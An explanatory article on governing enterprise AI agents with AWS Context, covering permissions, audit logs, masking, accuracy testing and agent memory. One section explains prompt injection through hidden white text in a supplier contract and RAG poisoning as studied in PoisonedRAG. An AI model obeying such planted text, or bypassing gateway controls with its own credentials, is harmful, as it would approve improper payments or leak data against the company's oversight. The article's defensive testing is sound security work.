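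Teleport has a product to sell, but the problem matters for AWS Context. Even if the graph search applies the manager's permissions correctly, the agent could then fetch the orders with a tool that can read every region.

### What the logs record

When an employee signs in through AWS's IAM Identity Center, a CloudTrail entry can include their user ID in an `onBehalfOf` field, as AWS's CloudTrail guide shows. An auditor can use that ID to trace an agent's call to that employee. If the entry shows only a role that 200 people share, the auditor can't tell which of them made the request.

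CloudTrail also omits some records an auditor would want. It doesn't record individual reads of S3 files unless the company turns that on. It doesn't record SQL that an agent runs over an ordinary database connection to Aurora either, so the company needs to turn on auditing in PostgreSQL for that. For Athena, CloudTrail records that a query ran but not its text, which Athena keeps in its own history for 45 days. A company that has to explain an answer a year later needs to save the queries elsewhere.

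Failed attempts can be missing from logs too. If an agent in a test account requests a role in the production account and AWS refuses, the production account's log doesn't record the refusal, according to AWS. A security team that monitors only the production account would miss repeated attempts.

Companies can also apply different rules to people and agents. AWS added two labels to IAM requests, `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP`, that identify calls made through its managed MCP servers. An administrator could let the director delete a table but block the same request when it comes through one of those servers. An agent that calls AWS directly, without MCP, wouldn't trigger the rule.

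### Tracing an insurance decision

Suppose the AI agent in AWS's water damage insurance example approves $8,000 for a ruined kitchen floor and cites clause 4.2, which covers "sudden escape of water" from a pipe. The reviewer checks the citation and finds that the agent quoted the clause correctly.

The plumber's report says the pipe had been leaking for months, and clause 4.9 excludes gradual leaks, so the agent should have refused the claim. The citation shows where the agent got its rule, but not whether the rule fits the facts or whether another clause overrides it.

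A fuller record would help the reviewer find the cause if it included everything the search returned, the version of the policy, and the facts the agent used. If the search returned clause 4.9 and the agent didn't use it, the error was in the model's reasoning. If the search never returned the clause, the graph may lack a link between the coverage and its exclusion, and a steward can add that link.

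Engineers should also check how citations get into the final answer. AWS Context attaches a source to each search result, but a language model then writes the reply and could cite the wrong clause. A simple program can check that every clause cited in the reply was among the search results and that any quotation matches the text. Someone who knows insurance still has to judge whether the agent applied the clause correctly.

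### Production data on Aurora branches

A branch inherits its parent's controls, including dynamic data masking, which changes what a query displays without changing the stored data. For example, a support worker might see `j***@example.com` while the billing system receives the full address.

Masking protects an email address only from users to whom the mask applies. A coding agent that tests migrations usually needs the right to alter tables, and companies often exempt accounts with such rights from masking. If the company masks the data for that agent, the test results can be misleading. For example, a migration that requires unique email addresses could fail because two customers' addresses look the same once masked.

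Masking names and emails also leaves details that can identify someone. The company's 20,000 orders a quarter come to about 217 a day. If it ships to 1,000 postal areas, each area gets an order every four or five days on average. A person who knows roughly when a neighbor received a parcel could probably find the order and see what else the neighbor bought.

If agents don't need real customer data, engineers can prepare a separate parent database with invented names and addresses, shifted dates and less precise locations, and create the agents' branches from it. Removing personal data from each new branch is riskier, because the agent may start work before the cleaning finishes. The cleaned parent may still not be anonymous, since a very large or unusual order could identify a customer.

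### Users who can read too much

An agent that inherits employees' permissions also inherits any mistakes in them. Suppose an administrator gave all staff access to a folder of salary files six years ago. Few people noticed, because they had to know where to look. An agent with a good search tool might find the files when an employee asks, "How does my pay compare with my team's?"

To check for this, the security team can sign in as an ordinary employee and ask agents about salaries, medical leave and planned layoffs. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer can also list permissions that a role hasn't used, which are good candidates for removal. This is worth doing before connecting a source to the graph.

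### Confidential facts in metadata and links

The table name `store_closures_march` reveals planned store closures even to someone who never opens the table. The table's description or its link to a list of stores could reveal more. Links that the graph learns from use are harder to anticipate. If the director's agent often joins a supplier's records to a table of acquisition targets, a search result based on that link could suggest that the company plans to buy the supplier.

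AWS says agents can follow only authorized relationships. A team should test this with a user who may read only one side of a relationship, such as the supplier's records but not the acquisition table. The results should not include the table's name or description, or any hint that the link exists.

The Iceberg copy of the graph's metadata needs the same test. Caylent says existing permissions carry through to the graph, but a user who can query the whole metadata table with Athena may be able to read the metadata without going through the graph. Until the team has tested this, only stewards and auditors should have access to that table.

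### False and malicious text in documents

An attacker can influence an agent without breaking into any AWS account. A supplier could send a PDF contract with white text on a white background saying that its invoices need no approval. People reading the contract wouldn't notice the text, but it would reach the model. Planting instructions in this way, whether hidden or visible, is called prompt injection.

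An attacker can also mislead a model with plain false statements. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) added five false passages for each target question to collections of millions of passages. Each one resembled the question, so that the search would find it, and supported the attacker's chosen answer. The models gave that answer about 90% of the time, and the defenses they tested, including rewording questions and removing duplicate passages, weren't enough.

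Those models are now old, and current ones may be better at spotting an implausible claim about public facts. Private facts are harder because a model has no independent way to check, for example, whether the company's return period is 30 days or 90.

Filters that look for malicious text are a weak defense by themselves. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and related attacks. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

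Limiting what the text can make an agent do is more promising. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system that plans its steps from the user's request before it reads any untrusted text, then tracks where each piece of data may go. It completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. This design can stop a contract from adding a payment to the plan, but a false return period could still end up in the answer.

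For the invented company, the most useful step is probably to keep outside documents separate from its own rules. A supplier's contract can be evidence of what the supplier promised, but it shouldn't define net revenue or set approval limits. The team can check this by putting a fake supplier memo with a 90-day return period in a test environment and confirming that the agent still cites the company's policy.

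### Test data in the graph

Engineers may also leave whole test datasets where AWS Context can find them. A staging copy called `orders_new` could look more relevant than the real orders table. If coding agents query the copy thousands of times a day, a ranking based on use could move it even higher.

The simplest protection is to keep test databases in a separate AWS account and not connect that account to the graph. If test and production tables share an account, administrators can deny business agents access to the test tables, which should also hide them from searches if inheritance works as AWS describes. An engineer can check this by adding a test table with a nonsense phrase in its description, such as "purple invoice lamp", and searching for that phrase as a business user. If the search returns a match, the exclusion failed.

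### What AWS Greenlight checks

At re:Invent, AWS also previewed Greenlight, a service that checks and enforces rules on what agents may do. A company can write a rule in ordinary language, such as "never refund more than $500 without approval". Greenlight can also draft rules from the company's procedures and from records of what its agents have done, according to *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026).

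The service then uses automated reasoning, which proves or disproves statements with mathematical logic. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) contrasts this with testing an agent's behavior one scenario at a time. A proof about the refund rule can cover every refund amount, including those that a thousand tests would leave unchecked.

Greenlight also looks for conflicting rules and risky combinations of permissions. For example, an agent that can read customer records may be safe, and so may one that can email suppliers, but an agent that can do both could send customer records to a supplier, perhaps because of an instruction in a contract it reads.

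After the company approves the rules, it can enforce them through AgentCore Gateway, which blocks a forbidden action before it runs. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) had already announced in March that the gateway could check each tool request against rules written in natural language. Greenlight's main additions seem to be drafting the rules and checking them for gaps and conflicts.

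Greenlight only partly controls data access. KBY Technologies cites a report that it starts with baseline rules against data sharing and privilege escalation (gaining more rights than intended). A rule could stop an agent from using an export tool, for example. But Greenlight governs actions, so a company still needs Lake Formation and PostgreSQL to control which rows a permitted query returns. An agent with its own Aurora password could also bypass any rules enforced only at the gateway.

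An AWS director told Millward that Greenlight offers "100 percent enforcement", but it enforces a rule only as written. If a company forbids sharing "customer data" but its rule lists only names and emails, an agent could send out order histories without breaking the rule.

### A test with two users

The finance director and the West manager, or test accounts with the same rights, can each give an agent the same five requests.

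| Request | Director should get | West manager should get |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter's net revenue | $1.0 million | $350,000, described as the West only |
| The email address on an East order | The address | A refusal |
| Tables about planned store closures | The table and its description | No match or hint that the table exists |
| The return period, with the fake supplier memo in place | 30 days, citing company policy | 30 days, citing company policy |
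| Anything about a "purple invoice lamp" | No match | No match |

The team should repeat the revenue and email requests through Athena and Aurora, since the two use different rules. An auditor who didn't run the tests should then try to work out from the logs who made each request and which tables the agent read.

Finally, an administrator should remove the manager's access to orders while the agent is running and have the manager ask for net revenue again. If the agent still answers, the team needs to find out whether it used an old credential, a saved result or a role of its own.

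## Measuring whether added context improves agents' answers

Access rules can keep the West manager's agent away from orders in the East, but they don't make its answers correct. AWS says business context does, and it has published three results for AWS Context, two from customers and one from Amazon.

### The BBVA, 3M and Amazon results

BBVA's agent answered 54% of its loan-default questions correctly with only raw data. With AWS Context, it answered 89% correctly in early testing and up to 97% after people corrected its mistakes, according to the BBVA executive whom Lagonsin quotes. At 3M, several teams queried the same sales order data during the preview, and the company says accuracy on its "top questions" doubled. Amazon says its context graph helped agents find the right dashboard 40% more often in one internal test.

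Lagonsin's report doesn't give the number of questions in any of these tests, who chose them, or who judged the answers. Of the three, only BBVA has a stated baseline. Its 35-point gain compares AWS Context with no business context, which is a low baseline because few banks would use an agent for loans without giving it at least a page of definitions. A good text file might have produced much of the gain.

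3M's accuracy doubled, so it can't have started above 50%. It could have risen from 45% to 90%, or from 20% to 40%, which would still leave most answers wrong. The top questions are probably also the ones stewards prepared for most carefully, so accuracy on rarer questions may be lower.

Amazon's figure has the same problem. "40% more often" is a relative increase, so it could mean that agents now find the right dashboard 70 times in 100 instead of 50, or 28 times instead of 20. The final success rate could be anything from just above zero to 100%. Even after finding the right dashboard, an agent still has to read the right number from it.

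### Accuracy after corrections

The 97% is the most attractive figure but probably the least useful for predicting how an agent will do on new questions. Suppose the invented company's agent gets 89 of 100 questions right, a specialist corrects the other 11, and the agent retakes the same test. A score of 97 would show that the agent can apply most of the corrections to the questions that prompted them. BBVA doesn't say in its statement whether it used new questions for its second score.

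In *Living Context Graphs*, Agrawal, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), who work for Genloop, a company that builds a context product, measured the effect of added context on answers. They took 499 questions from BIRD, a public collection of database questions with reference answers, and let their system learn from 353 of them. After each of these, the system compared its answer with the correct one and recorded the definition or rule it had lacked. The system did not learn from the other 146 questions, which needed the same kinds of rules.

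The system then answered 269 of the 353 familiar questions correctly (76%) and 53 of the 146 new ones (36%). The new questions were harder from the start, which accounts for part of the gap. Before any learning, the system got 49% of the familiar questions right and only 14% of the new ones. Comparing results on the 146 new questions alone removes this difference in difficulty. When the researchers deliberately let the system learn from those questions too, it got 87 right instead of 53, so having already seen the test questions added 34 correct answers, or 23 percentage points.

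The learning still helped, since the score on unseen questions rose from 20 to 53. How well a correction carries over probably depends on its content. If a BBVA specialist tells the agent that a loan is in default after a certain number of missed payments, that rule will help with every later applicant, while a correction to one applicant's income helps only with that applicant.

Bad corrections can undo much of the gain. Genloop's system checks each proposed rule against the question and its outcome before using it. When the researchers switched off this check and accepted every rule, the score on the 146 new questions fell from 53 to 29. This is some evidence for Farmer's worry about a graph that learns from agents' mistakes, though AWS Context may filter what it learns differently.

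### Studies from outside AWS

Other researchers have published more about their methods than AWS and its customers have. Most of them are independent of AWS but work for companies that sell context products, so they have a commercial interest in the results.

*A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* (Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 43 questions about insurance data in 13 tables. All three authors worked at data.world, whose platform the test used. GPT-4 answered 16.7% of the questions correctly when it received the table definitions and wrote SQL. It answered 54.2% correctly when it received an ontology of insurance terms and wrote SPARQL, which data.world's software translated into SQL. On questions that needed more than four tables, it got none right with the table definitions and between 36% and 39% right with the ontology.

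The ontology supplied business definitions, but it also meant GPT-4 no longer had to work out how to join the tables in SQL, so the test can't separate the value of the definitions from that of the translation software.

The 2023 numbers are also out of date. In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, Ganz and Perigaud (2026) reran 11 of the questions 20 times each for dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer. A semantic layer is a set of coded definitions from which software writes the SQL, so the model only has to choose the right metric and categories. When they wrote SQL themselves on the original tables, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex both scored 64.5%, compared with 32.7% for GPT-4 on the same questions. After dbt Labs added three simpler tables combining some of the originals, the two models scored 90.0% and 84.1%. With the semantic layer added as well, they scored 98.2% and 100%.

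Better models and tidier tables had thus closed most of the gap that Sequeda and colleagues found. In September, *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026) reported 220 correct answers out of 220 on the original tables, using descriptions that software had mostly generated from the data. The benchmark can no longer separate good systems from very good ones. The 220 answers came from only 11 questions, each asked 20 times, and a system that could answer 80% of all such questions would still have about a 9% chance of getting all 11 right.

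The remaining difference is how the two methods fail. dbt's semantic layer returns an error when it doesn't cover a question, while a model that writes its own SQL may return a plausible but wrong number. The agent in the net-revenue example writes its own SQL after searching AWS Context, so a buyer shouldn't expect it to match dbt's near-perfect scores.

The best evidence on plain written instructions comes from *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026). Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, another semantic layer vendor, but they tested a document that any company could write. An analyst who knew the data wrote roughly three pages (about 9,000 characters) explaining which tables to use, how to calculate each metric and what the odd values meant. Three models then answered 99 questions about a retailer's 25 tables, once with only the table definitions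 and once with the document as well.

| Model | Table definitions only | With the document | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 17.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 22.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 23.2 |

Many of the errors that the document prevented resembled the one with test accounts. For example, the inventory table recorded each store's stock every day, and models without the document often added up all the days, which gave totals about 1,000 times too high. With Opus, the document increased the input by only 22% and the average wait only from 8.1 to 8.7 seconds.

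About 30% of the answers were still wrong, often because the question needed a calculation that the document didn't define. The models also couldn't inspect the data or retry. A current agent would do both, so it would probably score higher, and the document might help less.

Some models seem to gain much less from context than others. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (2026) compares how well models predict a business system's behavior with all the relevant rules and with none. The gap was 12 to 19 points for GPT-5 and the Qwen models but less than one point for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, whose errors seemed to come from reasoning rather than missing rules. Predicting a system's behavior is quite different from calculating revenue, though. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) cites research in which a static semantic layer, a fixed set of definitions, lowered the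 accuracy of capable models.

### Searching for context or supplying all of it

AWS Context makes the agent search for what it needs, whereas Cube's document gave the model everything at once. Rumiantsau and Fokeev mention an internal experiment in which an agent that had to use tools to find similar knowledge did no better than a model with no business context.

In *SynthCorp*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) found the opposite. At Google, they simulated seven sets of company data, with up to 1,000 working tables as well as policy memos and incomplete catalogs, and gave three models 256 tasks. Retrieving a single document raised accuracy by 9 to 17 points compared with using only the table definitions. Letting the agent search in several steps added another 12 to 20 points.

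Company size probably explains some of the disagreement. Cube's retailer had 25 tables, few enough for three pages to cover most of what mattered, but no document that short could cover 1,000 tables. Google's researchers also deliberately put essential rules in documents, so an agent that didn't search was bound to fail many tasks. The invented company, with 400 tables but only 12 that agents use heavily, could reasonably try either method.

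In Genloop's system, the written definitions stored in the graph made the answers accurate, while the graph itself made those definitions cheaper and faster to find. When Genloop's researchers switched off the graph but kept the definitions, accuracy on new questions changed by at most one question per database, but each query cost 2.3 to 3.3 times as much and the typical wait was 1.8 to 3.4 times as long.

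*Beyond the Harness* (2026) reports a larger benefit from the graph. It scores how closely the structure of a model's SQL matches that of a reference query, from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.10 with only the question, 0.28 with retrieved text, 0.34 with a correct graph and 0.58 with both. But the researchers supplied that graph, while AWS Context has to infer many of its links. A query can also look quite different from the reference and still return the right number.

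None of these systems is AWS Context, so a company considering it needs its own test.

### Setting up a test

The invented company could start with 200 questions that employees asked over the past few months. If the team wrote the questions itself, it would probably choose ones that the catalog already covers. Most of the questions should be common, but some should be rare ones where a mistake would be expensive. About ten should have no good answer, such as a request for sales at a shop that doesn't exist.

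An analyst then writes a reference query for each question, and a second analyst checks it. This is slow but necessary. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) describes an audit that found errors throughout the reference answers in subsets of BIRD and Spider 2.0, two widely used benchmarks. Even careful reference answers reflect their writers' opinions. *Argo-Bench* (2026) points out that a test on real data can only measure agreement with the people who wrote the answers, and avoids the problem by simulating a food delivery business whose true figures are known. The company can't do that with its own orders, but it can use figures that finance has already closed, such as the $1.0 million. For anything that may still change, the team should run the reference query at the same time as the agent's, because a late refund would make yesterday's answer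 wrong.

The team then gives 100 questions to the steward, who can use them to improve the definitions and the graph, and withholds the other 100. Different wordings of one question must stay in the same half. If "What was net revenue last quarter?" is in the steward's half and "How much did we make from July to September after returns?" is in the withheld half, the agent has effectively already seen the second question.

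The same model then answers the locked questions in three versions:

| Version | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| No added context | Names of tables and columns |
| Written instructions | The same names, plus about three pages of definitions, rules and joins |
| AWS Context | The same names, plus a graph that contains the same definitions |

Vendors' tests usually lack the middle version, which is a useful comparison only if its instructions are good. The steward should spend about as many hours on them as on the graph, and whoever writes them must not have seen the locked questions. All three versions should use the same model version, settings, permissions and query tools, since a newer model could easily add more points than the graph does.

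AWS Context learns from agents' queries, so if the team runs the locked questions five times, the fifth run may benefit from the first four. The team should ask AWS whether the learning can be turned off and, if it can't, report the first run separately. The team should also clear any agent memory before each run.

### Grading the answers

Each answer should count as right, wrong or declined. BBVA's Gregorio Blanco said that in banking "a confident wrong number is worse than no number at all", but a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish wrong answers from declined ones. Suppose one agent gets 80 questions right and 20 wrong, while another gets 78 right and 4 wrong and declines 18. The first is more accurate, but a finance director would probably prefer the second. Declining is the correct response to the ten questions that have no good answer.

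A program can grade most of the numbers by comparing the agent's result with the reference result. It shouldn't compare the SQL, because two different queries can both be correct. *EntSQL* (2026), a set of questions built from real company data and private business rules, uses this kind of scoring.

Prose answers are harder to grade, and many researchers use a language model to grade them. *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (2026) reports that, in a test of a system at Amazon, automatic grading agreed with two senior data engineers on 83% of the cases where the engineers had a clear preference. If the invented company's grader were no better, it could misjudge about 17 of 100 answers, which may be more than the difference the company is trying to measure. A person should therefore read the prose answers without knowing which version of the agent wrote them.

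The team should also log the cost of each answer, including searches and queries, and how long the user waited. Recording the slowest 5% of waits helps too, because the average can hide long delays.

### How sure 100 questions can make you

A score on 100 questions depends partly on which 100 happened to be in the test. The usual rough estimate of this uncertainty is a 95% margin of

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

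where *p* is the share of right answers and *n* is the number of questions. BBVA didn't publish *n*. If it was 100, the margin would be about 10 points for the 54% score and 6 points for the 89% score, so the ranges would be 44% to 64% and 83% to 95%. They don't overlap, and chance would be a poor explanation for the gain.

If BBVA's three scores came from the same questions, with each answer marked right or wrong and the results rounded to whole percentages, the test had at least 35 questions. With exactly 35, the scores would be 19, 31 and 34 correct answers. The increase from 19 to 31 would still be convincing, but the increase from 31 to 34 (89% to 97%) would depend on only three questions.

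The margin of error covers only random variation in which questions were sampled. If BBVA's specialists chose questions whose rules they had just put in the graph, testing 10,000 of them would give a very precise result for the wrong kind of question. For a company deciding whether to believe the 89%, the choice of questions matters more than the number of questions.

When two versions of an agent answer the same questions, comparing their two ranges wastes information. A paired comparison, such as the exact McNemar test, uses only the questions where the results differ, because questions that both versions get right or both get wrong don't help show which version is better. In Cube's test of Opus 4.7, 45 questions were right both with and without the document, and 27 were wrong both times. With the document, 22 others went from wrong to right and 5 went from right to wrong. If the document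 had no effect, each of those 27 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 5 would happen only about 0.15% of the time.

The invented company is likely to see a smaller difference. Suppose the agent gets 78 of the 100 locked questions right with written instructions and 84 with AWS Context. The separate ranges, 70% to 86% and 77% to 91%, overlap so much that the test looks useless. But the same two totals could come from very different results:

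| | Fixed by AWS Context | Spoiled by AWS Context | Chance of a split this uneven if there is no real difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 6 | 0 | 3% |
| Result B | 14 | 8 | 29% |

Result A is fairly good evidence for the graph. Result B is weak evidence, though the eight spoiled answers are worth reading individually because one bad link might explain several of them. If so, the steward could fix the link, but the team would need new questions to test the fix.

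Rumiantsau and Fokeev judge that a test with 99 questions can reliably detect differences of about 10 points but is borderline for differences of 5. A company that expects a small gain therefore needs several hundred questions. Running each question five times shows whether the agent answers consistently, but it doesn't replace adding new questions.

Even a real gain may not be worth its cost. EconoTimes notes that customers still have to show that AWS Context improves the economics of a particular workflow. Suppose an analyst paid $80 an hour takes half an hour to find and correct each wrong answer. Six fewer wrong answers per 100 questions would save $240. Suppose also that the graph needs three more hours of a steward's time each month than the written instructions do, at the same rate. A company whose agents answer 100 questions a month would then only break even, before paying for any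 searches. At 1,000 questions a month, it would save $2,400 in analyst time for the same $240 of steward time.

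## Storing what agents learn from past interactions

A fair test of business context starts with an empty agent memory, but an agent that forgets everything is tiresome to use every day. Suppose the invented company opens an office in Dublin, and the manager there asks the agent for last quarter's net revenue in euros. If the agent keeps nothing from that conversation, the manager has to ask for euros again next quarter.

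The definition of net revenue belongs in the context graph because it is the same for everyone. The manager's preference for euros belongs in agent memory, under the manager's name, because the finance director still wants dollars. *How it works*, the documentation for AWS's memory service, makes much the same distinction between memory, which covers who the user is and what happened before, and document retrieval, which covers current information from trusted sources. A context graph that stewards have checked counts as a trusted source.

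The manager's request needs both. At €0.90 to the dollar, $1.0 million is €900,000, but if finance uses the quarter's average rate and the agent uses today's, the manager's figure won't match the accounts. The rule for choosing a rate should therefore be in the graph, even though the preference for euros isn't.

### How AgentCore Memory works

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory is part of AWS's agent platform. AWS introduced it at its New York summit in 2025, according to *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory*, HKU SPACE's repost of AWS's introduction.

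The agent's code saves each message as an event, with the time, a user ID and a session ID. Nobody can edit an event afterwards. These events are the service's short-term memory. The agent can reload an earlier conversation from them until they expire, which is after 30 days in one AWS example.

Long-term memory contains shorter records that a language model extracts from the events. Developers turn on "strategies" to choose what the model extracts, such as facts, preferences or a summary of each session. Without a strategy, it extracts nothing. At re:Invent 2025, AWS added episodic memory (AWS, *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents*, 2025). An episode records one task, including what the user wanted, what the agent tried and how it turned out. The service also compares episodes and records general lessons, which AWS calls reflections.

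For the Dublin manager, the preference strategy might produce this record:

> Context: The user asked for quarterly revenue in euros. Preference: Prefers revenue figures in euros. Categories: finance, currency.

Extraction runs in the background and takes 20 to 40 seconds, according to BestHub's *Boosting AI Agents with AgentCore Memory*, which summarizes an AWS post. A manager who starts a new session before extraction finishes may still get dollars.

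Before saving a record, the model compares it with similar older ones. It then adds the new record, merges it into an old one or skips it. AWS publishes the prompts for this step. The preference prompt includes an instruction to skip one-time events, so a request to see a single report in pounds shouldn't change the user's stored preferences.

The prompts treat contradictions differently. If the manager moves to New York and asks for dollars from now on, the preference prompt lets the model modify the record about euros. The prompt for facts instructs the model to add a contradictory fact as a new record, so if the manager mentions 12 staff in March and 20 in September, the memory could contain both numbers. But according to AWS's documentation, merging can delete superseded records, so the prompts may not describe the whole process. A team can check what happens by telling the agent something,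 contradicting it the next day and listing the records.

When the manager returns, the agent searches the records by meaning and adds the relevant ones to its context window. Since April it can also filter them by attributes such as department or date, according to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. Developers can delete records individually or in batches. The original message is stored separately as an event, so a company that has to erase someone's data must delete both the event and the records.

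The fact strategy takes facts only from users' messages and treats the agent's replies as background. This should keep many of the agent's mistakes out of memory, but the model may still save a user's mistake, such as a sales manager's message that misstates net revenue as $980,000. Engineers should tell the agent to follow the graph whenever a memory contradicts a shared definition.

### Who can read the memories

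In March 2026, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory began sending a notification whenever a record changes, which gives auditors a history to work from. In June, it added support for agents in one AWS account to use memories stored in another (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports cross-account access*, 2026).

The August change is probably more useful to the invented company. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports fine-grained access control* (2026) describes rules in AgentCore Gateway that limit signed-in users to their own memories. Previously, developers had to write more of this check themselves. They still need to name storage paths carefully. A rule that allows every path starting with `/actors/Ann` also allows `/actors/Anna`, so AWS recommends ending paths with a slash.

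In September AWS added a way to put data into long-term memory without saving it as events first. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports direct ingestion to long-term memory* (2026), this works for activity logs as well as conversations, so a company could extract a manager's preferences from the dashboards they open.

Reflections can combine several users' episodes. If the director's agent has been working on an acquisition, a lesson from that work could reach the West manager's agent. AWS warns about this and suggests limiting reflections to one user where privacy matters.

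Lake Formation's filters don't apply to session summaries or saved reports, so a summary could still show the East region's revenue after an administrator removes a manager's access to East orders. The administrator should also check the memories stored for that manager.

### Mem0, Zep, Letta and plain files

Mem0 also extracts short facts from conversations and can store them as a graph (*Beyond Dialogue Time*, 2026). In the design Mem0 published in 2025, a model could delete an old fact when a new one contradicted it. This keeps the memory consistent, but the agent loses the record of which currency the manager used to prefer.

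Zep stores facts in a graph with dates. When the manager switches from euros to dollars, Zep can mark the preference for euros as ended without deleting it. This is more useful for questions about the past, such as "Which region did this customer belong to in March?"

Letta grew out of MemGPT, a research system that moves text in and out of the context window much as an operating system moves data in and out of a computer's working memory. The agent uses tools to edit its own notes, so an outdated note may remain until the agent corrects it.

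Some agent products have memory built in. Amazon Quick has a personal graph, and coding agents such as Claude Code read instructions and notes from text files in a project. Files are easiest to inspect because an engineer can open them and use Git to see who changed a line.

| System | What it stores | What happens when a fact changes | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore Memory | Messages, facts, preferences, summaries and episodes | A model adds, merges or skips the new fact | Anyone with the right AWS permissions |
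| Mem0 | Short facts, optionally in a graph | A model updates or deletes the old fact (2025 design) | Developers with access to the service or its database |
| Zep | A graph of dated facts | The old fact gets an end date | Developers with access to the service or its database |
| Letta | Notes in the context window and a searchable archive | The agent edits its notes | Developers with access to the agent |
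| Project files | Instructions and notes | A person or an agent edits the file | Anyone who can open the project |

The Dublin manager probably can't use most of these tools directly. If the company wants employees to correct the memories stored about them, it may need to build a page for that.

*Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) develops the file approach further with SoMem, a system in which the agent organizes its notes in linked text documents and each statement links back to the original message. Software rejects edits that break those links. On LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, SoMem answered 89.0% of questions correctly. It scored 86.0% without access to the organized notes and 80.3% without the original messages. The larger drop without the original messages is a good reason not to let AgentCore's events expire too early, because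 the extracted records may have left out something the agent needs later.

### What the memory tests measure

LoCoMo has 1,986 questions and ten conversations, which average about 26,000 tokens each, according to *Chain-of-Memory* (2026). Two language models wrote the conversations from invented characters and timelines, and people then edited them for consistency, according to *Hippocampus* (2026). LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with its own chat history. Histories in the smaller version, LongMemEval-S, average about 115,000 tokens. The questions cover facts that changed, the order of events and cases where the right response is to decline to answer.

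Histories of this size fit in the context windows of many current models, so a memory system should at least beat an agent that reads the whole history. Fu and colleagues made that comparison, using the same model, GPT-6 Luna, to answer questions for every method. They also used BEAM-100K, which has 400 questions about 20 conversations and gives partial credit.

| Method | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S | BEAM-100K |
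|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context window | 84.2% | 65.8% | 50.9% |
| Mem0 | 80.3% | 72.8% | 49.0% |
| LightMem | 78.0% | 74.5% | 43.5% |
| E-mem | 86.3% | 65.2% | 43.4% |
| SoMem | 89.0% | 76.5% | 54.0% |

On LoCoMo, reading the whole history beat five of the six existing memory systems that SoMem's developers tested. On LongMemEval-S, which has longer histories, three of the six did better than reading the whole history. SoMem came first on all three tests, but its developers ran them and turned off the model's extra reasoning. Turning it off may have hurt the whole-history method most, because that method had to answer in one pass while SoMem could search repeatedly.

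The results vary widely by question type. On LongMemEval-S questions about facts that had changed, using the whole history scored 92% and Mem0 scored 91%. On questions about time, the whole history scored 42% and Mem0 62%. On questions about what the assistant had said earlier, LightMem scored 25%, compared with 96% for the whole history. AgentCore's fact strategy could have a similar weakness, because it doesn't extract facts from the agent's replies. Session summaries or the original events could supply that information.

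Scores from different publications are hard to compare. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) lists Mem0 at 92.5% on LoCoMo, 12 points above the result from Fu and colleagues. It lists Zep at 75.1% on LoCoMo and 71.2% on LongMemEval, and ranks its own system first on both, with 93.6% on LoCoMo and 95.6% on LongMemEval.

The choice of model could explain a 12-point gap. SoMem's score on LongMemEval-S rose from 76.5% to 90.2% when DeepSeek V4 Flash replaced GPT-6 Luna for both writing and reading the memory. *Memanto* (2026) cites analyses concluding that, as context windows grow, these scores increasingly depend on the model's reasoning rather than the memory design. *Agent Zero Memory* reports a smaller effect, with eight models scoring within 3.4 points of each other on LongMemEval.

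Vendors can also count the questions differently. LoCoMo includes 446 adversarial questions, which are designed to trick the agent into answering when it should decline. Mem0 left them out of its test, and many later researchers did the same. A system that gets 75% of the other 1,540 questions right but only 30% of the adversarial ones would score 65% on the full set. In 2025, Zep and Mem0 argued publicly about Zep's LoCoMo score, partly over how to count this category. Leaving out the adversarial questions removes some of the most relevant ones for a finance agent.

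AWS tested AgentCore Memory on 200 randomly chosen LongMemEval questions, according to CloudThat. With that many questions, a score of 70% would have a margin of error of about 6 points, which is too wide to distinguish systems with similar scores.

Newer tests are closer to what a company needs. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) checks whether agents avoid using memories that are no longer valid. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) has agents carry out tasks and checks whether they act on the latest information. The invented company could run a similar test by having the manager switch from euros to dollars, then asking the agent to send the quarterly report and checking which currency it uses.

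### Deciding what an agent needs

The Dublin manager may not need a memory service, because the agent could read the whole history every time. Four questions a month at 500 tokens each, including the answers, add up to 24,000 tokens a year, which is less than one LoCoMo conversation.

That gets expensive with long histories and many users. At a hypothetical $2 per million tokens, reading 115,000 tokens for each of 6,000 questions a month would cost $1,380. Reading 2,000 tokens of selected memories would cost $24, plus the cost of extracting, storing and searching them. Many model providers charge less for text they have recently processed, so the difference may be smaller.

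An overnight job that emails one revenue figure needs neither a graph nor memory, because an engineer can write the query and the currency into its code. An agent that answers unrelated questions from 200 employees about 400 tables would benefit from a graph but might not need memory. A support agent for a single product might not need a graph if its rules fit on two pages, but it should remember that a customer already tried restarting the device. The finance agent needs both if managers come back often and its definitions no longer fit in a text file.

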